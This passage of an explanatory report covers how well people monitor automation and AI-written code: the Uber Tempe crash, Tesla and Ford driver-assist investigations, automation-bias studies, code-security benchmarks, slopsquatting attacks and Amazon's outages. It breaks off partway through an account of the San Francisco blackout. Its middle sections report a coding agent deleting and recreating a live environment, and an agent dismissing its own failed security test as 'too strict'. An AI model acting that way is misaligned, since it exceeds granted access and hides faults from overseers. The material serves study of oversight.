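If catching a mistake takes four steps and a person succeeds at each one 90% of the time, they will catch 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the mistakes. If the AI fails once in 1,000 demands, the AI and the person together will fail about once in 2,900.

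### Six seconds in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe in March 2018 relied on its operator in emergencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later compared the car's data with video of the operator. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
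|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Places her partly in its lane and plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency, but holds back the brakes for a second and sounds no alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
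| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | Travels at 37 mph | Brakes |

The car needed about 22 metres to stop from that speed. The operator would have had about four seconds to start braking if she had detected the pedestrian when the radar did. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. By the time the software identified an emergency, only immediate full braking could have stopped the car in time, and the alert came a second later.

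Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had the software hold back the brakes. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency brake to prevent radar interference. The operator therefore had to notice the danger without help. She was streaming a video and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so on any one trip she had little reason to expect an emergency. Less than five months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, Fortune (2019) reported.

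The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

### Drivers who supervise a car

Uber's operator was a trained employee with written rules, but Tesla sells Autopilot and Full Self-Driving to the public as Level 2 systems that need a fully attentive driver. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these frontal crashes, NHTSA could work out how long the hazard had been visible before impact. An attentive driver could have seen it for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19. Among 135 crashes where NHTSA could examine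 the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked in the last second before impact or not at all.

These figures show that several seconds is not enough time to react if the driver is not looking. They do not measure what share of Autopilot's mistakes drivers catch, because a driver who brakes in time does not appear in a list of crashes.

Taking control can also cause a crash. In its detailed analysis, NHTSA found 55 cases in which the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these, the crash came within five seconds. Campbell (2026) reported that NTSB investigators had confirmed that the driver in a separate, fatal Tesla crash overrode the Full Self-Driving system.

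NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add controls meant to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 99% of the cars had the update by January 2026, but not whether their drivers pay more attention. NHTSA had opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of it and could easily reverse it. When NHTSA tested the update with the cabin camera obscured, it found no difference in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

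The concern now extends to Full Self-Driving. In March 2026 NHTSA moved an investigation of 3.2 million cars to a more detailed stage. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare that impaired the cameras. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system gave no warning or gave one only just before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in September a member of Congress asked for action over 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. A sleeping driver cannot catch the system's mistakes, though the videos do not show how often drivers fall asleep.

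Ford's hands-free driving system uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road three times, for one second in total. Each glance reset the warning timer, so the system rated the driver attentive, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). A week later in Philadelphia, another driver using the same system hit two stationary cars and killed both their drivers. The driver who hit them had been drinking and was probably using a phone. When NTSB investigators held a phone at the top of the steering wheel and looked at it, the system recorded them as watching the road.

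The NTSB also cites an IIHS comparison in which cars with partial automation crashed no less often than similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. If the automation prevented some crashes, the drivers' lapses may have cancelled out the benefit.

### How quickly drivers take over

Many experiments measure the time between a car's request for the driver to take over and the driver's first action. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, gives an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases from the literature, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Among 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, the average was 1.14 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels 85 metres in 2.72 seconds and 36 metres in 1.14 seconds.

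*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations their lane-keeping could not handle. The takeover requests came only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the cars left the lane. The study treats 2.72 seconds as the minimum a driver needs, but this threshold is lenient because it is an average, and many drivers take longer.

The first touch of the wheel is also weak evidence that the driver has understood the situation. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that mental load and understanding also affect the quality of a takeover. If the system fails silently, the driver gets no request to take over. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which drivers braked later after silent failures than when driving manually, and distracted drivers responded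 more slowly and left their lane more often.

### People who check advice

A control room operator may have minutes instead of seconds to respond, but can still rely too much on the machine, which researchers call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues gave 80 students a simulated flight task with gauges to watch. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that mattered, while students with an aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events it failed to flag. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

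Raja Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) tested 24 people in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. The participants steered and managed fuel while supervising an automatic engine monitor. They caught 33% of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it varied. In a second experiment, people whose only job was to supervise the monitor caught nearly all of its failures. The sessions were short, so the second result does not contradict Bainbridge's point about long watches.

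Students in a laboratory have less at stake than grid operators, and few controlled studies have tested current AI in control rooms. A more recent comparison comes from medicine, where *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025), reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors. Doctors given correct advice by a language model scored 85% on diagnosis, while those given advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73%. Both groups had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, so training alone did not protect them from the errors.

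### People who review code

Reviewers miss many faults even in code written by people. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The developers found 2.3 of them on average, a fifth found none, and nobody found all seven.

AI assistance can give people false confidence in their work. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Neil Perry and colleagues gave programming tasks to 47 people, 33 of whom had an AI assistant. The assisted group wrote less secure code overall and was more likely to believe that its code was secure. *Lost at C* (2023), by Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues, found a smaller effect among 58 students. Serious security bugs were at most 10% more common in the assisted group. Both experiments studied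 people writing code with early models. Reviewing a finished change from a modern agent is probably harder, because the reviewer did not help write it.

An AI reviewer can also influence where people look for mistakes. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2025), Rosalia Tufano and colleagues had 29 experts review programs with and without an AI-written review. Those who started from the AI's review concentrated on the parts of the code it mentioned. They reported more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

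A high volume of changes makes these problems worse. If an agent produces 3,000 changes a week and a proper review takes 15 minutes, reviewing them all takes 750 hours a week, or about 19 full-time reviewers. Three full-time reviewers would have a little over two minutes for each change.

### What makes a watcher more useful

Alarms help if there are few enough to act on. Before the 1994 explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to the Health and Safety Executive's report. A useful alarm also tells the operator what is wrong. *From Awareness to Intent* mentions an experiment in which cars failed without warning, and drivers took over better when the car projected its planned path onto the windscreen, presumably because they could see that the path was wrong. The NTSB wants Ford's driver monitoring to count short distractions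 over a longer period and to tell when a driver is looking at a phone rather than the road. The EU has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

The watcher also needs a reason to disagree. Petrov knew that a real attack would probably involve more than the five missiles the system reported, and ground radar had not confirmed them. A company can give operators a similar basis for disagreeing by having them record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People using these methods followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice and an explanation straight away, though they liked the methods less. For code, a specific instruction may help most. In *Less Is More* (2022), by Larissa Braz and colleagues, 150 developers reviewed a change that contained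 a vulnerability. Asking developers to look for security problems made them eight times as likely to find it, and adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement.

Adding a second person to monitor the system may help less than expected. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made about as many automation bias errors as people working alone. So keeping a second operator in the car might not have prevented the Uber crash, although a colleague might have objected to the operator watching a video.

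Bainbridge suggested keeping operators in practice by letting them control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or by using a simulator if this is impractical. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little experience of trouble. She also warned against making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A software company can avoid this problem by planting known faults in changes it will never release, much as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted faults, their true catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between 78% and 97%.

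None of this helps an operator who is afraid to stop the system. A plant may lose a day's production in a shutdown, while nobody sees the accident it prevented. Managers therefore have to give operators formal authority to stop the system, as agencies such as CISA recommend, and also accept some unnecessary shutdowns without punishing anyone.

### When the check counts as protection

Chemical engineers already limit how much they rely on a person. In layer of protection analysis, a method for deciding how many safeguards a hazard needs, they typically assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm once in ten times. They allow even this much credit only if the alarm is independent of whatever caused the problem, the required action is clear and the operator has enough time, usually at least ten minutes. Applied to AI, the same approach would give roughly these results:

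| Human check | Time | Independent information | Reasonable credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver of a Level 2 car that fails silently | Seconds | Yes, through the windscreen | Little |
| Control-room operator with a separate pressure gauge and an alarm | 20 minutes | Yes | Up to a tenfold reduction in risk |
| Programmer who reviews five changes a day and writes separate tests | Hours | Yes | Whatever catch rate planted faults show |
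| Programmer who approves 100 changes a day from the agent's own summaries | Minutes | No | Little |
| Remote assistants when a blackout makes a whole fleet ask for help | Seconds or minutes | Camera images | Little until the queue clears |

Bainbridge set a stricter rule for failures that develop within seconds. They need a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. A Level 2 car breaks this rule whenever it depends on its driver to react to a sudden failure, so it needs an emergency brake that works without the driver.

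When a person is assigned to catch a system's mistakes but cannot do so, that person still gets the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone", in an article of the same name, because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber over the Tempe crash, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

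That case is less one-sided than the phrase implies, because she could have watched the road and did not. Holding people responsible can also make them more careful. In another experiment by Skitka and colleagues, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), students who knew they would have to justify their accuracy made fewer errors. But this works only if a careful person could have caught the mistake in the time available. If a car signals its driver to take over half a second before it leaves its lane, the driver can't react in time, and holding the driver responsible would not prevent similar crashes.

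## How reliable AI-generated code is and which checks find its faults

Software companies already check code for programmers' mistakes before and after customers get it. They run automated tests, have another programmer read each change, scan it for known errors and release it gradually. People disagree about whether these checks are enough when an AI writes the code.

Generated code is easier to check than a pedestrian detector because it is a conventional program. Engineers can read it, link each line to a requirement and test its parts separately. Supporters of ordinary checks add that coding agents help with the checking by writing tests, finding old bugs in other people's programs and quickly repairing their own mistakes. They also point out that people write faulty code, and the analyst Holger Mueller says in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* that AI code should be measured against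 the human error rate.

Those who want stronger checks reply that agents write more code than people can read. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 61.4% of the changes agents proposed had no recorded human review. Generated code also tends to look tidy, which makes wrong assumptions hard to see. Because many companies use the same few models, a mistake that one model tends to repeat can end up in thousands of programs, a risk that Mueller also mentions.

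### Code that works but can be attacked

In 2021, researchers found that about 40% of the code an early assistant suggested for security-relevant tasks was vulnerable. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six much newer agents. They removed the code containing each of 150 real vulnerabilities and asked the agents to write it again. Each vulnerability became three tasks: rewriting a function, a whole file and a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the software should do but did not mention security. Wu and colleagues then ran two sets of tests hidden from the agents, one to check whether the program worked and the other to attack it.

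The agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, but it was only 25.1%, and the other agents' rates ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. About 72% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were vulnerable, and a company that tested only whether the software worked would have released them.

Wu and colleagues took every task from a place where the original developers had left a vulnerability, and they favoured difficult tasks, so this result does not mean that three-quarters of all generated code is insecure. No human programmers attempted the tasks, so the results are not evidence that agents write less secure code than people do.

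The results varied greatly with the kind of weakness. The table gives combined figures for all six agents, with an illustration of each weakness.

| Weakness | Example | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program reads past the end of a list | 34.3% |
| Injection | The program runs text from a visitor as a command | 23.9% |
| Access control | One customer can open another's order | 18.3% |
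| Server-side request forgery | A stranger can make the server fetch a private internal page | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | A public profile includes the user's home address | 0.7% |

Agents did best when the defence was part of careful coding, such as checking the length of a list, and worst when it depended on a policy that the instructions left out. For example, an agent cannot tell from the code alone whether a clerk is allowed to see a customer's address. The last two rows cover only 15 of the 150 vulnerabilities, but all six agents did badly on them.

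Wu and colleagues then repeated the test with four of the agents and added one sentence asking for secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working, secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other agents improved by 16 or 17 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro by only one. More than half of the solutions still failed, but adding the sentence takes almost no effort, so companies have little reason to leave it out.

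More detailed instructions may also help, but the evidence is limited. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) gave models written security requirements for web applications. With the requirements, 86% of the working programs withstood every attack, compared with 65% without them. But the number of programs that both worked and were secure barely changed, at 18 of 28 with the requirements and 17 without. With so few programs, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

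### Packages that do not exist

Programmers get much of their code from packages, ready-made components they install by name from public registries such as PyPI and npm. Language models sometimes recommend a package that does not exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers the invented name, uploads malicious code and waits for others to install it.

In an experiment with models from 2023 and 2024, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned and open-source models 21.7%. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the experiment with five newer models and almost 200,000 answers. The newer models invented between 3.6% and 5.0%. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones, which had barely improved.

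An invented package name does no harm until someone registers it, because the installation fails. Of the 2,282 names in Churilov's study, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov tested models without tools, but an agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error message and will probably correct some of these mistakes itself.

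*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) proposes having a program look up each package name in the registry before installing the package. The lookup doesn't help once an attacker has registered an invented name, so the paper adds a second program that judges whether an existing package looks suspicious. In the paper's tests of models that run on a user's own computer, invented names appeared in at most 10% of answers to routine requests, but in 40% to 73% of answers to requests designed to provoke them.

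A company can avoid guessing which package names are real by letting its systems download only packages on an approved list. Asking a second model to check the names is a weaker defence, because all five models in Churilov's study invented 104 names in common.

### Faults that surface after release

Beyond benchmarks, which test agents on chosen tasks, studies of real projects measure how often other developers later had to repair agents' code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared 2,012 changes by agents with 4,063 by people, all accepted into popular open-source projects by the end of June 2025. They looked for later changes that fixed a fault in the original within 30 days, and used human annotators and a language model to confirm the link. Such a fix followed 3.68% of agents' changes and 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents'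 changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

The study also supports the claim that agents repair their work quickly. About 70% of the fixes to an agent's changes came from that same agent, and half of all fixes were made within a week. But the study includes only faults that someone noticed.

The number of changes can matter more than the fault rate. A company whose programmers release 1,000 changes a week would need about 23 fixes at the human rate. If agents raised the total to 3,000, it would need about 110 fixes at the agents' rate. Those 3,000 changes would need only about 70 fixes at the human rate, so slightly more than half of the increase comes from the larger number of changes and the rest from the higher fault rate.

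*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports a more favourable result from 37,623 changes made in roughly the same period. Within 90 days, projects had undone work in the affected file after 6.1% of changes by OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% of those by Cognition's Devin and 11.5% of those by people. The rates for the other three agents were close to the human rate. These rates may include reversals of other changes to the same file, which would help explain why they are so much higher than the rates of confirmed fixes.

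Kraishan also found suspicious security patterns in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of people's. The scan looked for text such as a password written directly into the code, so it could not detect a missing permission check. The agents in Wu and colleagues' study were worst at avoiding that kind of omission.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) examined more than 60 million bug fixes by people and identified who had made the previous change to the same file. Claude Code had made that change only a third as often as its share of all changes would predict. This result may overstate how reliable agents' code is, because it leaves out bugs that agents fixed. If agents write most of the fixes to their own work, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, the count could miss most of their faults.

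*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found that programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-labelled change. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so the extra fixes may simply reflect that they were busier in general.

None of these studies could assign tasks at random, and people may give agents the easier ones. The agents studied are also more than a year old. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that caused them and suggests that better models may explain a decline in bugs over time. But recent changes have also had less time for their bugs to come to light. For ordinary bugs, the evidence from 2025 puts agents near the human rate, perhaps a little above it. The evidence is much less informative about security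 flaws, which can stay hidden far longer than 90 days.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

A project's acceptance of AI-generated code is weak evidence of the code's quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined bug fixes that AI agents had written and projects had accepted, and found that neither acceptance nor its speed reliably indicated quality. A stricter test is whether a project's maintainers would accept a change after examining it closely.

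FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, tries to measure how reliable AI-generated code is. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of well-known open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers also listed "blockers", faults for which they would refuse a change. A change with any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it earns points for the criteria it meets, including readable code and useful tests.

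Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria, and its instructions leave some requirements for the agent to infer. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of a program, the agent should also fix the same bug in a similar part. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Grok 4.7 28.6%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

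A maintainer can reject code that works, so these scores do not mean that half of the code is broken. In one task from the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all warnings through a new function. For longer warnings, its code sent only the first line through the function and printed the other lines directly. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the function sends its output, the lines of a single warning would go to different places. The maintainer treated this as a blocker.

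The benchmark has no human score, and changes written by people would probably fail some of its criteria too. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project had accepted, and its audits often found cases that the accepted changes had overlooked. During one audit, an AI agent discovered a security vulnerability in a project's existing code. Human reviewers confirmed the vulnerability, but this is a single example. Cognition sells a coding agent, so the results are more credible because outside maintainers controlled the criteria.

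### The Amazon outages

The best-known outages in this debate happened at Amazon, which disputes much of the reporting. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes in mid-December 2025. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a system for 13 hours. The agent had the same permissions as its operator, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval. Employees also described an earlier disruption involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer.

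Amazon blamed user error, a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and argued that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to examine their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. No customers contacted the company about it. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", though it had earlier told the newspaper only that the second event did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

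The two accounts of the December event conflict less than they seem to, because the newspaper describes what the agent did and Amazon explains why it was able to. A person with the same access could also have deleted the system. But Brent Ellis, an analyst quoted by Tech Brew, argues that human operators know what they should leave alone, while an AI will use whatever access it has to reach its goal.

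The March 2026 outages were separate and affected Amazon's shop. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four severe incidents in one week. During the worst, customers could not check out or see prices for nearly six hours. Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, received more than 22,000 reports, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon attributed this outage to a software deployment.

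An internal Amazon note for an engineering meeting described a "trend of incidents" over several months. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Roytburg reports that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

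Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it reviewed had involved AI tools, and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. It denied introducing a new approval rule and said the newspaper had corrected parts of its first report. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless states as fact that Amazon introduced extra senior reviews. Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents* relays a Business Insider report of a temporary programme to slow changes to about 335 important systems.

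The internal note covered several months and Amazon's statement covered only a few recent outages, so both could be accurate. Neither gives the number of AI-assisted changes, so we cannot tell from the outages whether such changes fail more often than others. If Amazon's account is right, better tests of generated code would not have prevented the wiki incident, because the agent wrote no code. Limiting how much of the online shop one engineer could affect at a time would have helped, whatever the source of the mistake.

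### One flaw from prompt to production

A coding agent can work carefully and still introduce a security flaw, as one of Wu and colleagues' tasks shows. Kimi K3 was asked to rewrite part of a Java program that imports archives uploaded by users. The files in each archive use YAML, a text format for lists of settings. Kimi K3 read 11 other files for context, then wrote 207 lines of code that used the YAML library's standard loading function. That function also accepts tags that tell the program to create other kinds of object, so an attacker could upload a file that made the server run harmful instructions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the problem by using a restricted loader.

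Kimi K3 wrote 27 checks for its own code, found and fixed a problem with damaged archives, and expanded the set to 33. The code passed all 14 of the benchmark's hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. A company would have such security tests only if someone had thought of the attack.

If a company had accepted the experiment's code and prepared to release it, static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it, could have flagged the unsafe function within seconds if it had a rule for it. It can also find many simpler mistakes. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes code with a missing definition, a fault such tools can often detect, that stayed in a project for more than three weeks. A missing permission check is harder for them to detect, because that requires information about who is supposed to have access.

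If the scan missed the unsafe function, the company might install the new version on 1% of its servers and watch for errors. Customers' ordinary archives would import correctly, so the company would see no errors and install the new version on every server.

Limited permissions could make the flaw much less useful to an attacker, though they would not remove it. An attacker who took over the import service would gain little if it could read only uploaded archives and could not connect to other machines, but could take every customer's records if it ran with an administrator's password.

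Once someone noticed the attack, the company could roll back to the previous version within minutes. This would close the hole but would not recover stolen data. The same checks have different strengths against other faults:

| Check | A change that makes a shop's checkout fail under heavy load | An agent that deletes a live system |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Find it if they imitate heavy traffic | Do not apply if the agent acts directly |
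| Static analysis | Usually misses it | Does not apply if the agent acts directly |
| Staged release | Finds it if the trial includes a busy period | Limits the damage if the agent can reach only one region at a time |
| Limited permissions | Have little effect | Prevent it |
| Rollback | Restores the checkout within minutes | Works only if the agent could not delete the backups |

### Tests that repeat the mistake

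Suppose a shop asks an agent to delete accounts that have been inactive for a year. The shop means accounts with no logins, but the agent assumes it means accounts with no purchases. The agent writes code that deletes those accounts, then a test that creates an account with no purchases and confirms that the code deletes it. The test passes because it checks the code against the agent's own interpretation.

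When an AI agent misreads a request and then writes both the code and its tests, the same misunderstanding makes both wrong. This is a common-cause failure. Suppose independent tests would catch 90% of faults. If half of the faults come from misreading the request, and the agent's own tests catch none of those but 90% of the rest, they catch 45% overall. The number of missed faults rises from 10 in 100 to 55.

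An agent can also dismiss a correct warning. Wu and colleagues examined 20 of Kimi K3's failures and found that it sometimes decided not to fix a security problem that its own tests had revealed, reasoning that the test was "too strict".

Some precautions address part of the problem. FrontierCode runs an agent's tests on the original, unrepaired program, where they must fail. This exposes tests that would pass whatever the code did, but it would not expose the shop's faulty test, which fails as required because the original program deletes no accounts. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that finalises the tests before an agent writes the code and hides them from that agent. The agent then cannot tailor its code to the tests, but if the same model writes both, it may still misread "inactive" both times.

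Using a different model helps to some extent. At least one of Wu and colleagues' six agents produced a working, secure solution for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25% for the best agent alone. All six failed on the other 56%. If their failures had been independent, all six would have failed on only about 24% of the tasks, so different models often fail on the same ones.

The shop could do better by writing a few tests itself, because it knows what it wants the code to do. A test in which a customer logged in last week but has never bought anything would take a minute to write and would catch the mistake immediately.

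### Stronger checks for greater damage

For changes that affect critical parts of a business, Wharton's article recommends senior review, a way to roll back, a record of what the agent did and trials that show how far a failure could spread. Code that controls a water pump needs more checks than these, and code that displays a museum's opening hours needs fewer. Nobody has measured how many faults each combination of checks would stop, so the levels below are based on judgement.

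| Software | Serious result of a fault | Checks before release | Limits on the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page with a museum's opening hours | Visitors arrive at the wrong time | Agent's own tests and static analysis | Rollback |
| Online shop's checkout | Lost sales or wrong charges | Also tests from another source, approved packages and human review of payment code | Staged release with automatic rollback |
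| Login system and customer records | Theft of private data | Also written access rules, simulated attacks and a security specialist's review, with proofs for small critical parts | Minimal permissions, and no agent access to live records |
| Water pump controller | A burst pipe or an injury | Also links from every requirement to code and tests, and independent trials on a simulated plant | A separate pressure cut-out, manual control and installation by an engineer |

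The requirements rise most sharply where restoring the old software cannot undo the harm. A shop can refund a wrong charge, but nobody can make stolen medical records private again. A pump can burst a pipe before an operator has time to restore the old software, so the pressure cut-out has to work without the generated code. An AI agent may write the controller's program but should not be able to install it.

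These checks are slow, but that matters less for a pump controller, which may need only a few software changes a year, than for a shop, which may change its software hundreds of times a week. Engineers therefore have time to examine every line of the pump's code, even if an agent wrote it in minutes.

A company should also classify software by the systems and data it can access. If the museum's web page runs on the same server as its ticket sales and has access to the customer database, a flaw in the page could expose every visitor's details. The museum would have to apply the same checks to the page as to the database or, with less work, remove the page's access.

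## How failures spread through a larger system

Engineers who test a museum's web page and its customer database separately might approve both, even though a flaw in the page could expose the database. Safety engineers have long disagreed about whether evidence that each part of a system is safe can show that the whole system is safe. The question matters more as companies connect AI components to one another and to power, transport and communication networks.

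### Building a case from the parts

Supporters of compositional assurance believe that engineers can assure a whole system from its parts if each part has a contract. The contract states what the part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Engineers then check that something in the system or its operating conditions guarantees each assumption. For a car that never exceeds 10 metres a second (22 miles an hour), three of the contracts might be:

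| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detector | Visibility of at least 50 metres | It reports every stationary obstacle at least 25 metres ahead |
| Planning software | Reports at 20 metres or more | It orders the brakes on within half a second |
| Brakes | At least 15 metres left when the order comes | The car stops within 10 metres |

The detector reports obstacles at 25 metres, which satisfies the planner's requirement of 20. The car covers at most 5 metres while the planner reacts, which leaves the 15 metres that the brakes need. If a supplier later offers a cheaper detector that reports obstacles at 12 metres, its contract will not meet the planner's requirement, and the engineers will know this before anyone drives the car.

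With contracts, engineers who replace one part need to check only that part and its connections. Otherwise, they would have to test every combination of parts, which soon becomes impossible. A product with ten parts, each available in five versions, has almost ten million combinations.

Xiaofei Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* extends this idea to trained models. Each safety claim is a machine-readable record of a property, its measured value, the evidence and the conditions under which it holds. When developers combine components, rules calculate what the claims imply for the combination, and a program blocks the release if the result breaks the company's policy. In one example, two models that vote on an answer score 0.8 and 0.6 for resistance to attack, and a cautious rule gives the pair the lower score.

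That rule is cautious only for some designs. Suppose the scores mean that one model withstands 80% of attacks and the other withstands 60%. If the product needs both models to be right, the pair might withstand only 40%, because the 20% of attacks that defeat the first model and the 40% that defeat the second may be different attacks. If one correct model is enough, the pair withstands at least 80%. Zhao allows for other rules, but choosing the right one requires knowing how the parts interact.

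### Accidents in which every part works

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that anyone could know how failures would spread through the most complicated systems. *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, describes two properties that make a system prone to disaster. The system's parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see, and one event follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene, which Perrow called tight coupling. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding more ways for parts to interact.

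Nancy Leveson believes that many accidents come from interactions between parts that each work as designed. The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 is a well-known example. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the legs jolted their own sensors as they unfolded, and the software treated the signal as a landing and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Sensors of that type often gave such a signal, and the software met its written requirements, which did not mention the jolt.

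Unlike Perrow, Leveson argues that engineers can prevent such accidents if they analyse how the whole system is controlled. Other critics point out that Perrow's theory is hard to test, because almost any system looks complicated and tightly coupled after an accident. Air traffic control has both properties, yet its safety record is very good.

Contracts are good at exposing conflicts between assumptions that people have written down, but they do much less to reveal an assumption that nobody noticed making. A complete contract for the lander's sensors would have included the jolt, but to write it, someone would have had to realize the jolt was relevant.

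### The San Francisco blackout

A power cut in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025 exposed such an assumption in Waymo's service:

1. A fire at a substation cut off 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, Fortune (2025) reported.
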